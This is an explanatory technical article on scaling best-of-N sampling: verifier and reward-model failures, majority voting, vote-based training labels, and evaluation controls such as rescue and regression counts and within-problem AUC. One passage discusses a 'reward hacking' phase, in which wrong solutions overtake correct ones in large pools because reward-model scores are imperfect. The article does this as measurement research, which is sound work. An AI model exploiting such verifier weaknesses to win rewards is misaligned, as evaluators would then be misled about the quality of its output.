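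If scores are Gaussian, then with enough samples the highest-scoring solution almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the averages. Success therefore rises and then declines if the correct solutions have the higher average and the wrong ones have the wider spread. Yano and colleagues call this phase reward hacking. It may explain the peak at 400 samples in 2021, but nobody has published the score distributions needed to check. The verifier with the wider spread above is also in this phase, although its success is still rising at 1,000 samples.

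They also estimate where the wrong solutions catch up. The highest of N Gaussian scores lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. Setting the two groups' highest scores equal gives the crossover

N* = exp[ (difference between averages)² / (2 × (difference between standard deviations)²) ].

For a gap of 2.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the exponent is 6.25/0.18, or about 34.7, so the formula puts the crossover at about 10^15 samples. Yet in the pool of 100, a wrong solution already scores highest 74% of the time. The formula fails because it leaves out the solve rate, p. It treats both groups as having N members, but at a 1% solve rate the correct group has only N/100.

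Yano and colleagues give a version that includes p, with pN correct solutions and (1 − p)N wrong ones. At N = 100, it puts the best correct score at 2.5 and the best wrong score at 3.9, so the wrong solutions start ahead. They left this correction out of their practical method because it hardly changed accuracy in their tests. But their simulated problems had solve rates between 5% and 50%, where the correction matters much less than at 1%.

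The theory assumes independent samples, continuous scores and a pool that grows large while the solve rate p stays fixed. The last assumption fits poorly when correct solutions are rare. At a 1% solve rate, a pool of 1,000 samples contains only about ten correct ones, which is too few to treat as a large number. For the equal-spread verifier in this case, one of the theory's formulas for Gaussian scores in large pools predicts a failure rate of 0.04%, but direct calculation gives 11.5%. The four phases describe the limit that the success rate approaches as the pool grows, and at low solve rates it may take an enormous pool to get close to that limit.

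Yano and colleagues used six recent open reward models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, to score the 10,000-sample pools released by Brown and colleagues. The pools cover 2,878 problem-solver pairs. For each reward model, they report averages in three settings: GSM8K and MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and MATH with the older Pythia-12B. Correct solutions had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and wrong solutions had the wider spread in 16. When problems were examined individually, 71% met both conditions for a rise followed by a decline.

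That doesn't mean success declined on 71% of the problems. For the four reward models with published totals, accuracy over the whole collection rose at every doubling from 32 samples to 8,192. With an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. The crossover may often lie beyond 8,192 samples. The standard deviation can also overstate the risk that a wrong solution gets the highest score. On GSM8K, all six reward models gave wrong solutions scores with a longer tail on the low side, and a few very low scores widen the spread without helping any wrong solution win.

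On the subset of problems where Yano and colleagues did find a decline, the same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 15.7% at 32 samples to 4.9% at 8,192. They selected these problems because accuracy declined on them, so the result shows how much a larger pool can reduce accuracy, but not how common such problems are.

The paper's remedy is to stop sampling early. The method fits two overlapping Gaussians to the scores, treats the higher one as the correct solutions, and stops once the pool has passed the estimated crossover. With the Skywork model, it raised accuracy at the largest budget from 4.9% to 8.6% on the declining problems, left overall accuracy about the same, and used 28% fewer samples. At a 1% solve rate, however, it would have few or no correct solutions to fit. It can stop after as few as 32 samples, which would contain 0.32 correct solutions on average, so the higher Gaussian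 would usually describe the higher-scoring wrong solutions.

### Why average solve rates mislead

These calculations apply to one problem with a known solve rate, whereas benchmarks usually report an average over many problems. That average can't simply replace p in the formulas. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 27% on MATH, which would give 96% coverage at ten samples if every problem had that solve rate, but its actual coverage was 61%.

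A rough model accounts for most of the difference. The solver almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Suppose it never solves those and has the same solve rate on all the others. That rate must be 41% to keep the average at 27%. Ten samples would then include a correct solution for nearly all of the other 84 problems and none of the 44, for a total of 65%.

The precision ceiling falls in the same way. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a solve rate of 27% on every problem would give a ceiling of 87%. In the rough model, the ceiling is 93% on the 84 problems and zero on the rest. That averages 61%, which is 26 points lower than the average solve rate alone would suggest.

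An average false-accept rate can mislead too. Iyengar reports that unit tests on CodeContests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but a great many for a few. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' accept rates for both correct and wrong solutions varied with the difficulty of the question. For a problem with a 1% solve rate, the verifier therefore needs a false-accept rate of 0.001 on that particular problem, which a low average across the benchmark doesn't guarantee.

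The spread of solve rates also explains how coverage grows. On any one problem, the chance that all samples fail shrinks exponentially. At a 1% solve rate it is 37% after 100 samples and under 1% after 500. But Brown and colleagues had found that average coverage often follows a power law, which is much slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by averaging the single-problem formula over all solve rates:

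coverage = 1 − the average of (1 − p)^N over the problems.

Let p be the chance that one sample solves a given problem. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1), the share of problems still unsolved after N samples shrinks roughly like N^(−b). If b = 0.3, halving that share takes about ten times as many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more samples, while the average fell more slowly, as a power law, because a small number of problems had tiny solve rates.

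Problems with solve rates well above 1/N are already covered at N samples, and those well below it mostly aren't, so the newly covered problems have solve rates of around 1/N. To reach 90% precision on such a problem, a verifier can accept only about one in 1,000 wrong solutions at N = 100, and about one in 100,000 at N = 10,000. A verifier with a fixed error rate will therefore eventually stop benefiting from new coverage, and the plateaus of 2024 are consistent with this.

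When wrong answers are penalized, drawing more samples can make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave a model up to 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, stopping at the first program to pass the tests. They awarded one point for a correct program, deducted between zero and eight points for a wrong one, and gave nothing if no program passed. When wrong programs lost points, the best limit on the number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though extra attempts carried no penalty, and for weak models with heavy penalties the best limit was zero.

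For a single problem with known rates, the success formula gives no such intermediate optimum. More attempts always help if accepted solutions are right often enough to be worth submitting, and otherwise the user shouldn't try at all. The optimum comes from having a mixture of easy and hard problems. Suppose half the problems have a solve rate of 50% and half 1%, with t = 0.9, f = 0.05 and a penalty of one point. The average reward is 0.19 with one attempt and peaks at 0.34 with five, when the verifier has accepted a solution for nearly all the easy problems. After that, almost all the solutions it accepts are for hard problems, where five in six accepted solutions are wrong, and the average reward falls to 0.10 by 100 attempts.

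## How can a verifier score well without telling right from wrong?

A verifier that ranks solutions almost at random can still pick a correct one more than 80% of the time. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained small verifiers to choose among eight solutions to each GSM8K problem, written by the open model Qwen3-1.7B. One verifier, given only the text of each solution, picked a correct solution for 82.23% of the problems, but its within-problem AUC was 0.519. This is the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one to the same problem, averaged over problems with both kinds. Random scores would give 0.5.

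### When almost any pick is right

The two figures are compatible if most samples are correct. Suppose that on 100 problems the solver gets all eight samples right on 70 and all eight wrong on 8. The other 22 pools are mixed, with 55% of their samples correct. A random pick is right on about 82 problems, the worst possible verifier on 70, and a perfect one on 92. The AUC depends only on the 22 mixed pools, but most of the accuracy comes from the 70 problems where every pick is right.

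A random pick from eight samples is right as often as a single sample, so single-sample accuracy is the baseline a verifier has to beat. Li and Zhu plot this baseline but don't give its value. It must be below 83.4%, because they describe a verifier with that accuracy as an improvement. The text-only verifier's AUC is so close to 0.5 that it probably added little to the solver's accuracy. They also don't report a majority vote on the same pools, so their results can't show whether any of their verifiers beat one.

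This verifier had 2.6 million parameters and no pretraining, so its failure is weak evidence about large reward models. But comparing it with a slightly larger verifier shows that accuracy can change little when the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones changes a lot. The larger verifier, which read the solver's hidden states (the internal activations behind its text), had an AUC of 0.724, but its accuracy was 86.86%, less than five points above the smaller one's.

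On MATH-500, accuracy was even less informative. One hidden-state verifier scored 87.9% on solutions from Qwen3-14B, with an AUC of 0.537. Another scored 87.0% on solutions from Qwen3-4B, which had reasoned at length before answering, and its AUC was 0.884. Simply picking the shortest of the eight solutions scored 87.6% with the 14B solver. (That was the best of several simple rules on those pools, chosen after the fact.)

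With the 14B solver, accuracy stayed at 87.9% when the pool grew from 8 to 64 samples. Li and Zhu suggest that many of their pools were already close to the limit set by coverage. But a verifier with an AUC of 0.537, which is close to chance, could produce the same result even if coverage were well above accuracy.

### What voting converges on

As the pool grows, a majority vote settles on the modal answer, the one the solver is most likely to give. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove how fast this happens. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and q that of a more common wrong answer. Then

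chance that the vote is right ≤ e^(−N(√q − √p)²).

A standard argument gives this bound. Track the correct answer's lead over the wrong one, which rises by 1 with probability p and falls by 1 with probability q at each sample. The correct answer can win only if the lead ends at zero or above. For any x greater than 1, the chance of that is at most the average of x^lead, which after N samples is

(1 − p − q + px + q/x)^N.

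Choosing x = √(q/p) makes this as small as possible, namely (1 − (√q − √p)²)^N, and the exponential above is slightly larger.

In the invented pool from the first section, the correct answer had a 3% share and the popular mistake 40%. The upper bound on the vote's chance of being correct is 12% at ten samples and less than one in a billion at 100. The bound falls more slowly when the shares are closer. If the correct answer has a 30% share and a wrong one 35%, it is 82% at 100 samples, 15% at 1,000 and practically zero at 10,000. When the correct answer is the most probable one, a similar bound implies that the vote's error rate shrinks exponentially as samples are added.

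With enough samples, then, the vote's accuracy on a benchmark is simply the share of problems on which the modal answer is right.

### Voting on hard science questions

That share can be small. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science benchmark. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

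A few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. If 20% of samples are correct and a wrong answer is more common, a vote over many samples loses 20 points relative to a single sample. If 40% are correct and no wrong answer is as common, the vote gains 60. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and confirmed them on the other 151, with the thresholds fixed beforehand. Llama's result is less surprising than Qwen's because Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

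Trusting the vote only when most samples agree might avoid the harm. The table shows the share of questions on which the most common answer was correct, grouped by how many samples agreed on it.

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Even when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong almost half the time. For Llama, strong agreement was no better a sign of a correct answer than weak agreement, although only 35 questions had strong agreement. Bahuguna also tested a gate that drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a majority vote over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, about the same as always taking the vote. None of the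 22 settings tried did meaningfully better.

A second gate used token entropy, a measure of the solver's uncertainty about each next word, and it failed too. It averaged entropy over about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna then measured Qwen's confidence at the answer token, as the odds it gave its chosen option over the next best. Across the whole benchmark, these odds exceeded about 22,000 to 1 for 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones. But among samples for the same question, the odds did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect ones.

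A score can look informative across a whole benchmark because the solver is more confident on questions it tends to get right, but still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Confidence was also extremely high for samples that disagreed with the most common answer, with typical odds of at least 780 million to one.

### Votes with a verifier attached

A weighted vote can make a verifier look useful when the result depends almost entirely on how many solutions reach each answer, as it did when Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM-540B's solutions by their probability. If every solution gets the same score, the weighted vote picks the same answer as a plain vote. The same happens in a large pool if the scores vary at random around the same positive average. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for bell-shaped score distributions, that the result in a large pool depends only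 on each answer's probability and the average score of its solutions.

*Believe Your Model* (2026) gives a more recent example with Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, a set of 30 contest problems. A single sample scored 34.5%, a plain vote 46.7%, and a vote weighted by the model's confidence 47.3%. The weighted vote beat a single sample by almost 13 points, but the plain vote achieved all but 0.6 points of that gain. Picking the solution with the highest confidence scored 40.0%, so the confidence scores did carry some information. Comparing the weighted vote only with a single sample would greatly overstate their value, so the controls in the next section include a plain vote on the same pool.

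### Judges that solve the problem again

A language-model judge can reproduce a vote while seeing only one solution. It might solve the problem itself and accept the solution if the final answers match. In the extreme case, the judge does nothing else and gives each answer with the same probability as the solver.

On an easy problem where the solver is right 70% of the time and makes one particular mistake 10% of the time, this judge accepts 70% of correct solutions and 10% of those with the mistake, so it looks like a decent verifier. On the invented problem, it accepts 3% of correct solutions and 40% of those with the popular mistake. Averaging many verdicts on each solution doesn't help, because the average approaches the probability that the solver gives that answer, so best-of-N with this judge becomes a majority vote.

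Real judges also read the solution, and they may notice an error they would have made themselves. A judge may also be stronger than the solver, or come from another developer and make different mistakes. But models from different developers still share many errors. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026, not the group behind *Generative Verifiers*) that tested two much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. Questions that both models consistently got wrong were 3.5 times as common as expected if the models erred independently.

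### Scores for familiar-looking solutions

A reward model can also favour solutions that look like the correct ones in its training data. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what four open reward models rely on by removing the question, swapping it for another problem's, changing its numbers, or cutting parts of the solution. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four mathematics tests, when the reward model chose the best of 16 solutions for Qwen or 8 for Llama.

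| Solver and reward model | Single sample | Full input | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step scores | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, outcome scores | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, step scores | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With Llama, the two reward models kept 71% and 77% of their gains over a single sample when they weren't shown the question. A verifier can't check whether a solution answers the question without seeing the question, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The Qwen result is weaker evidence. The reward model improved on a single sample by only 2.1 points even with the question, so removing the question could hardly have reduced the gain by much.

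Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence and don't really check whether a solution follows from the problem. Their results also fit a more favourable explanation. A solution usually restates the important facts of its problem, and a reader can find an arithmetic slip or a faulty inference without seeing the question. But that reader can't tell whether the solution misread the question. If a common mistake comes from overlooking one word of the question, the solutions that make it may be coherent throughout, and a reward model that assesses only coherence will give them all high scores.

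The swapped questions don't count against the reward models. A perfect verifier would reject every solution to the wrong problem and have no basis for choosing among them, so its accuracy should fall to about that of a single sample, as happened with Llama. Changing the numbers in a question also altered the scores greatly, especially on GSM8K, but that isn't a fault either. In a separate test, the scores changed most when Xu and colleagues left only the final answer. This suggests that the reward models weren't simply matching the final answer to an expected one, though they wouldn't ordinarily be given such a stripped-down input.

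### Training labels from votes

A verifier can also learn to favor common answers from its training labels. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model samples several solutions to each problem and receives a reward for those that match its own most common answer, so it doesn't need an answer key. If a verifier's training labels also come from votes, they mark a solution as correct when it gives the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

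*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 18 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. Voting on the answer rewards the 18 and gives the 10 correct solutions nothing. Training then makes the wrong answer more probable, so it is likely to win the next vote by a larger margin.

Their audit of this kind of training found that the labels can still look accurate. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 problems, about 94% of rewards were right at both the start and end of training. In the last stretch, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong solutions. Overall accuracy stays high because the vote correctly gives no reward to wrong solutions outside the largest group. Suppose all 32 solutions are wrong and the most common answer appears four times. The vote then labels 28 solutions correctly, but the four it rewards are all wrong.

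The labels were worse for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the audit's counts, 29% of its positive rewards on MATH-500 problems and 48% on AMC problems went to wrong solutions.

Even when trained on true labels, a verifier can score well on ordinary data by learning little more than which answers are common. To train a verifier, Shen and colleagues collected 3,648 solutions with true labels. Marking a solution correct only if it had the most common answer would have been right for 84% of them. Only 153 were correct solutions with a less common answer. They gave each of these about 32 times as much weight in training as a correct solution with the most common answer, and also gave extra weight to wrong solutions with the most common answer. On solutions from a model trained on votes, the verifier accepted 52% of wrong answers before this training and 18% after it.

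### When wrong labels cancel out

Training on votes works better than these error rates suggest. With Qwen3-1.7B on 40 AMC problems, Shen and colleagues found that vote-based rewards raised single-sample accuracy from 46% to 55%, averaged over three runs. Rewards from the answer key raised it to 65%, so the votes delivered about half the improvement. (Both figures are for the same problems used in training.)

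*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training update combines the signals from many problems, and a problem's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the label errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. For example, 256 equal errors in unrelated directions add up to only about 16 times one error, while 256 equal signals in the same direction add up to 256 times one signal.

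To test this, they compared updates based on votes with updates based on the answer key, using the same solutions. They estimated the cosine between the two average updates, which is 1 when both point the same way. For five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimates were between 0.997 and 1.013. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.) They also corrupted correct labels on purpose, with these results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

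| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Answer key, labels flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, labels flipped by solution length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key, labels flipped by solution length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

When a fifth of the labels were wrong, random errors left the direction intact, but errors that all followed the same rule nearly destroyed it. Rewarding the answer of a randomly chosen sample also introduces a slight systematic bias, because it favours frequent answers on every problem.

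Matching directions at each step didn't produce equally good models. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote-based rewards and to 84.5% with the answer key. Wilson and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model. They found that errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

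Wilson and colleagues also trained on far more problems, drawing 256 per step from about 29,000, whereas Shen and colleagues' AMC runs went through the same 40 problems 30 times. Wilson and colleagues expect vote-based training to do worse when it repeats the same problems, because the same errors accumulate. Repetition may explain much of the difference in tone between the papers, but neither varied it while keeping everything else fixed.

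The result also depends on which model is trained. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with noisy labels and with rewards derived from the models' own outputs. The Qwen models improved on new problems in mathematics and science. The Llama models soon got nearly the maximum reward in training but improved much less on new problems. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was also among the models for which Wilson and colleagues had found that the vote-based update initially pointed in the right direction.

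Wilson and colleagues trained solvers, so their result may not apply to verifiers. A verifier trained on labels from votes might also average out mistakes specific to single problems. But it would still learn any mistake that recurs across many problems, such as overlooking the word "each" in a price. If the test labels also came from votes, that mistake would be counted as correct.

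## Which measurements separate discrimination from agreement?

A verifier that copies the majority vote can have the same accuracy as one that reads the solutions and often judges them correctly. An experimenter has to break down the results to tell the two apart. This requires only ordinary sample pools from one solver, an answer key and the verifier's scores.

### Sorting the pools

The experimenter first keeps only the mixed pools, where selection can matter, and records their share of the total. If that share is one in ten, a verifier that gains 20 points on the mixed pools gains only 2 on the whole benchmark.

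The mixed pools then fall into two groups: majority-right, where the vote returns the right answer, and minority-correct, where it doesn't. A verifier that copies the vote scores 100% in the majority-right group and 0% in the minority-correct group. A verifier can therefore be right in the minority-correct group only when it disagrees with the vote.

The results should also be reported by solve rate, in bands such as 10–50%, 1–10% and under 1%. Among correct answers that lose the vote, a verifier might recover most of those that make up 30% of the samples but hardly any of those that make up 3%, and a single average would hide this difference.

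A benchmark's difficulty labels are a poor substitute for a model's measured solve rate. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared a critique-writing verifier with majority voting on the easiest and hardest levels of MATH, using solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The verifier's relative advantage reached 30% on the hard problems. But people assigned those levels, and a given model might solve a problem on the hardest level 60% of the time or 0.1% of the time, so the figure doesn't show how rare the correct solutions were.

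Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured difficulty directly. They drew 64 solutions per problem from each of 15 models, averaged the solve rates and sorted the problems into quarters. Verifiers accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions on harder problems, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected followed no clear trend. A true-accept rate averaged over a benchmark will therefore tend to be too high for the hard problems, where correct solutions are scarcest. (An average over 15 models still isn't the solve rate of one particular solver.)

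### Rescues and regressions

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) defines an override as any change from the majority answer to another. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and a regression if it replaces the right answer with a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged.

Take N problems with R rescues and D regressions, and let S be the number of problems that both the vote and the verifier get right. The verifier is right on S + R problems. The vote is right on S + D, because a regression can only happen where the vote was right. Subtracting gives

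change in accuracy = (S + R)/N − (S + D)/N = (R − D)/N.

If there are O overrides in total, the same quantity is (O/N) × (R/O − D/O), the override rate times the difference between the rescue rate and the regression rate. So accuracy can stay the same either because a verifier never overrides the vote or because it overrides often and the rescues and regressions cancel out.

Suppose there are 100 mixed pools of ten samples. In each pool, seven samples share one answer and three share another. The majority is right in 70 pools and wrong in 30. Verifier A always picks the majority answer. Verifier B picks the correct answer in 55 of the 70 pools where the majority is right and in 15 of the 30 where it is wrong. The table compares both verifiers with three selectors that never read a solution.

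| Selector | Right, of the 70 | Right, of the 30 | Total right | Overrides | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | undefined |
| Verifier B | 55 | 15 | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| One sample at random | 49 | 9 | 58 | 30 | 30% |
| Coin toss between the two answers | 35 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 30% |
| Always the less common answer | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 30% |

A and B are both exactly as accurate as the vote. On the 30 minority-correct pools, B is right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss, while a rule that always takes the less common answer is right every time. On the other 70, A is always right and B is less accurate. Neither group of pools on its own gives any reason to think that B can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

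Rescue and regression counts together separate discrimination from agreement. B makes as many rescues as the coin toss, but 15 regressions instead of 35. Compared with a random pick, it makes six more rescues and six fewer regressions. If a selector ignores the text, about 30% of its overrides here will be rescues, because the vote is wrong in 30% of the pools. B's rescue rate is 50%, which is better than blind overriding but only enough for its rescues to offset its regressions.

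A test therefore has to report both groups. A selector that never reads a solution can get a perfect result in either one.

### Ranking within a problem

These counts depend only on the solution each selector ranks first, whereas the within-problem AUC uses the whole ranking. Some researchers instead report a pooled AUC, which compares every correct solution with every incorrect one, including solutions to different problems.

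In an example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers two questions ten times each. For the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one answer is correct and all ten get a score of 0. The AUC pooled across both questions is 0.9, but the scores can't help choose an answer to either one.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

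pooled AUC = λ × (AUC for pairs from the same problem) + (1 − λ) × (AUC for pairs from different problems),

where λ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. In the example above, 18 of the 100 pairs do. Scores win half of those, counting ties as half a win, and 81 of the other 82, which gives 9 + 81 = 90 wins out of 100. In a test with 500 pools of equal size, λ is at most 1 in 500, so the pooled AUC measures almost nothing except how well the scores compare solutions to different problems.

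How much this matters varies a great deal, as these measurements show:

| What the score is based on | Pooled AUC | Within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's reading of software patches (Iyengar) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The solver's hidden states after four tokens (Bulut) | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| The task's difficulty alone | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The top row shows patches written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Iyengar found that a task's average score correlated with its solve rate (r = 0.59), which slightly inflated the pooled figure. The middle row shows Bulut's reconstruction of a published result in which hidden states seemed to predict, almost from the first words, whether a solution would succeed. The solutions were written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, for MATH problems. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the prediction was no better than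 chance. The bottom row comes from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), where the score did not depend on the run it was supposed to judge.

The same difficulty arises with code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested predictors of whether programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b were correct. The predictors worked across benchmarks largely because they identified problems the model tended to fail. They had limited ability to rank programs for the same problem.

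The within-problem AUC removes the effect of difficulty but not the effect of popularity. Suppose A scores each solution by the number of samples that share its answer. Its AUC is then 1 in the 70 pools where the majority is right and 0 in the other 30, which averages 0.70. If B gives all solutions with the same answer the same score, its AUC is also 0.70. The AUC therefore also needs to be split by whether the majority is right or wrong, which gives 1 and 0 for A, and 0.79 and 0.50 for B.

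### Best-of-k from a single pool

Best-of-N gives only one result per pool, right or wrong, and doesn't measure performance on smaller pools. An experimenter could estimate that performance by repeatedly drawing k of the N samples at random and checking whether the highest-scoring one is correct, but *V-STaR* (2024) points out that this estimate has high variance and takes a lot of computation. An exact formula gives the average over all possible draws.

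Sort the N samples by score, highest first. The sample at rank i wins a draw of k samples if the draw includes it and takes the other k − 1 from the N − i samples ranked below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

best-of-k = the sum of C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k) over the ranks i of the correct samples.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) already contains a version of this formula, and Singhi and colleagues used it too. The formula is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samplings of the pool, because any k of the N independent samples have the same distribution as k fresh ones.

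Suppose three of 100 samples are correct and the verifier ranks them 2nd, 5th and 40th. The estimated success rate is 3% for k = 1, 16% for k = 10, 28% for k = 50 and zero for k = 100, because the verifier ranks a wrong solution first. When k is close to N, the draws share most of their samples, so the estimate for one problem is very noisy and is only informative when averaged over many problems.

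The formula assumes that no two samples have the same score. Judges that only accept or reject often produce ties, and if a program breaks them by file position, the result depends on the order of the file. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, replaces each tied sample's correctness mark of 0 or 1 with the average for its tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

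### Controls for other clues

In the invented pools the vote was always 7 to 3, so the size of the lead carried no information. In real pools it often does. Suppose that 60 of the 100 pools have a large lead, with the majority right in 50 of them, and 40 have a small lead, with the majority right in 20. A rule that keeps the majority answer when the lead is large and takes the runner-up when it is small gets 50 of the 70 pools where the majority is right and 20 of the 30 where it is wrong, for a total of 70. Half its overrides are rescues. The rule matches B's accuracy and rescue rate without reading any solutions. A fair baseline therefore has to use the full vote counts, and a verifier's rescue rate should exceed the share of pools with a similar lead in which the majority is wrong.

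Length is another simple clue. When Bulut looked for early signs of failure within single problems, he found them concentrated in three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so a rule that rejected short solutions might have done as well. Li and Zhu included length among their baselines, along with the number of steps and several measures of the solver's confidence. It's best to choose such rules before looking at the results, because the best of many rules can do well by luck.

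Confidence needs testing on the same pools as the verifier, because how well it identifies correct answers depends on the solver. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested four measures of confidence on five reasoning models. All four were better at identifying questions a model tended to answer correctly than at finding correct answers to a given question. With gpt-oss-20b, the within-question AUC was near chance on every measure, while the small model Gemma 4-E4B did comparatively well on all of them. A verifier that only matched confidence would therefore score near chance on gpt-oss-20b's answers but fairly well on Gemma 4-E4B's.

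A common answer also has an advantage that doesn't depend on the verifier's judgement, because each copy is another chance at the highest score. The invented pool of 100 has 40 copies of one wrong answer, so best-of-N would return that answer 40% of the time even if the scores were random. Keeping one randomly chosen solution for each distinct answer removes this advantage. Ma and Zhang ran a related test in which gpt-oss-120b chose from a list of the five most common answers.

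A verifier that sees such a list can work out the answer and look for it there, so it also has to solve each problem without the list. Ma and Zhang give an example of what this control can reveal. On 150 contest questions, a vote over 16 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose by 14 points when eight solutions from the stronger Qwen3-30B could override the vote if at least five of them agreed on a different answer. But Qwen3-30B's own 16-sample vote did slightly better than the combination, at 84.2%, so the weaker model's solutions had apparently contributed nothing.

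Qwen3-30B was writing new solutions there, but the same comparison works for a verifier that only judges. The most informative problems are those the verifier can't solve. If it picks a rare correct solution to one of them, it probably didn't do so by recognising an answer it would have reached anyway. (It may still have used one of the other clues.)

The last control is to test the verifier on solutions from a model it was not trained on. A verifier trained on one model's solutions may have learned that model's habitual mistakes, or even its layout. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also found that verifiers rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions when these came from stronger models, so a good result on a weak solver's mistakes may not carry over to a strong solver's. If the verifier uses a passing score, the experimenter should reset it for the new solver.

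### Two statistical traps

Small sample pools put some problems in the wrong group. Suppose 60% of the solver's samples on a problem are right and the other 40% share one wrong answer. With enough samples the majority vote would always be right, but with nine it is wrong 27% of the time, so 27 out of 100 such problems would count as minority-correct. A verifier that merely drew nine new samples and took another vote would have no ability to discriminate, but it would still get 73% of those 27 right, or about 20 rescues. It would also make about 20 regressions among the other 73, which a paper that reported only the minority-correct group would leave out.

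Solve rates have the same flaw. If a problem's true solve rate is 0.1%, a pool of 100 solutions contains a correct one only about one time in ten. When it does, the observed rate is at least 1%, or at least ten times the true rate, so the problem falls in the wrong band.

The remedy is to use one set of samples to find each problem's solve rate and usual majority answer, and another to test the verifier. Bulut used new samples in a similar way to check whether some partial solutions really had intermediate chances of success. He had selected those that led to the right answer in one, two or three of four attempts. In four new attempts, 58% of them again succeeded one to three times, so the selection alone didn't explain the intermediate success rates.

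Leaving out only the sample under test isn't enough. Suppose an experimenter measures difficulty by giving each sample the success rate of the others in its pool. If c of n samples are correct, a correct sample gets (c − 1)/(n − 1) and an incorrect one gets c/(n − 1). As Bulut points out, every incorrect sample outranks every correct one, so the within-problem AUC is exactly zero.

A related error occurs when a noisy judge's scores are used both to select a solution and to measure its quality. The highest-scoring solution probably benefited from some luck, so those scores can overstate how good it is. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, prove that if a judge has scored every solution several times, an unbiased estimate requires leaving at least one of those scores out of the selection.

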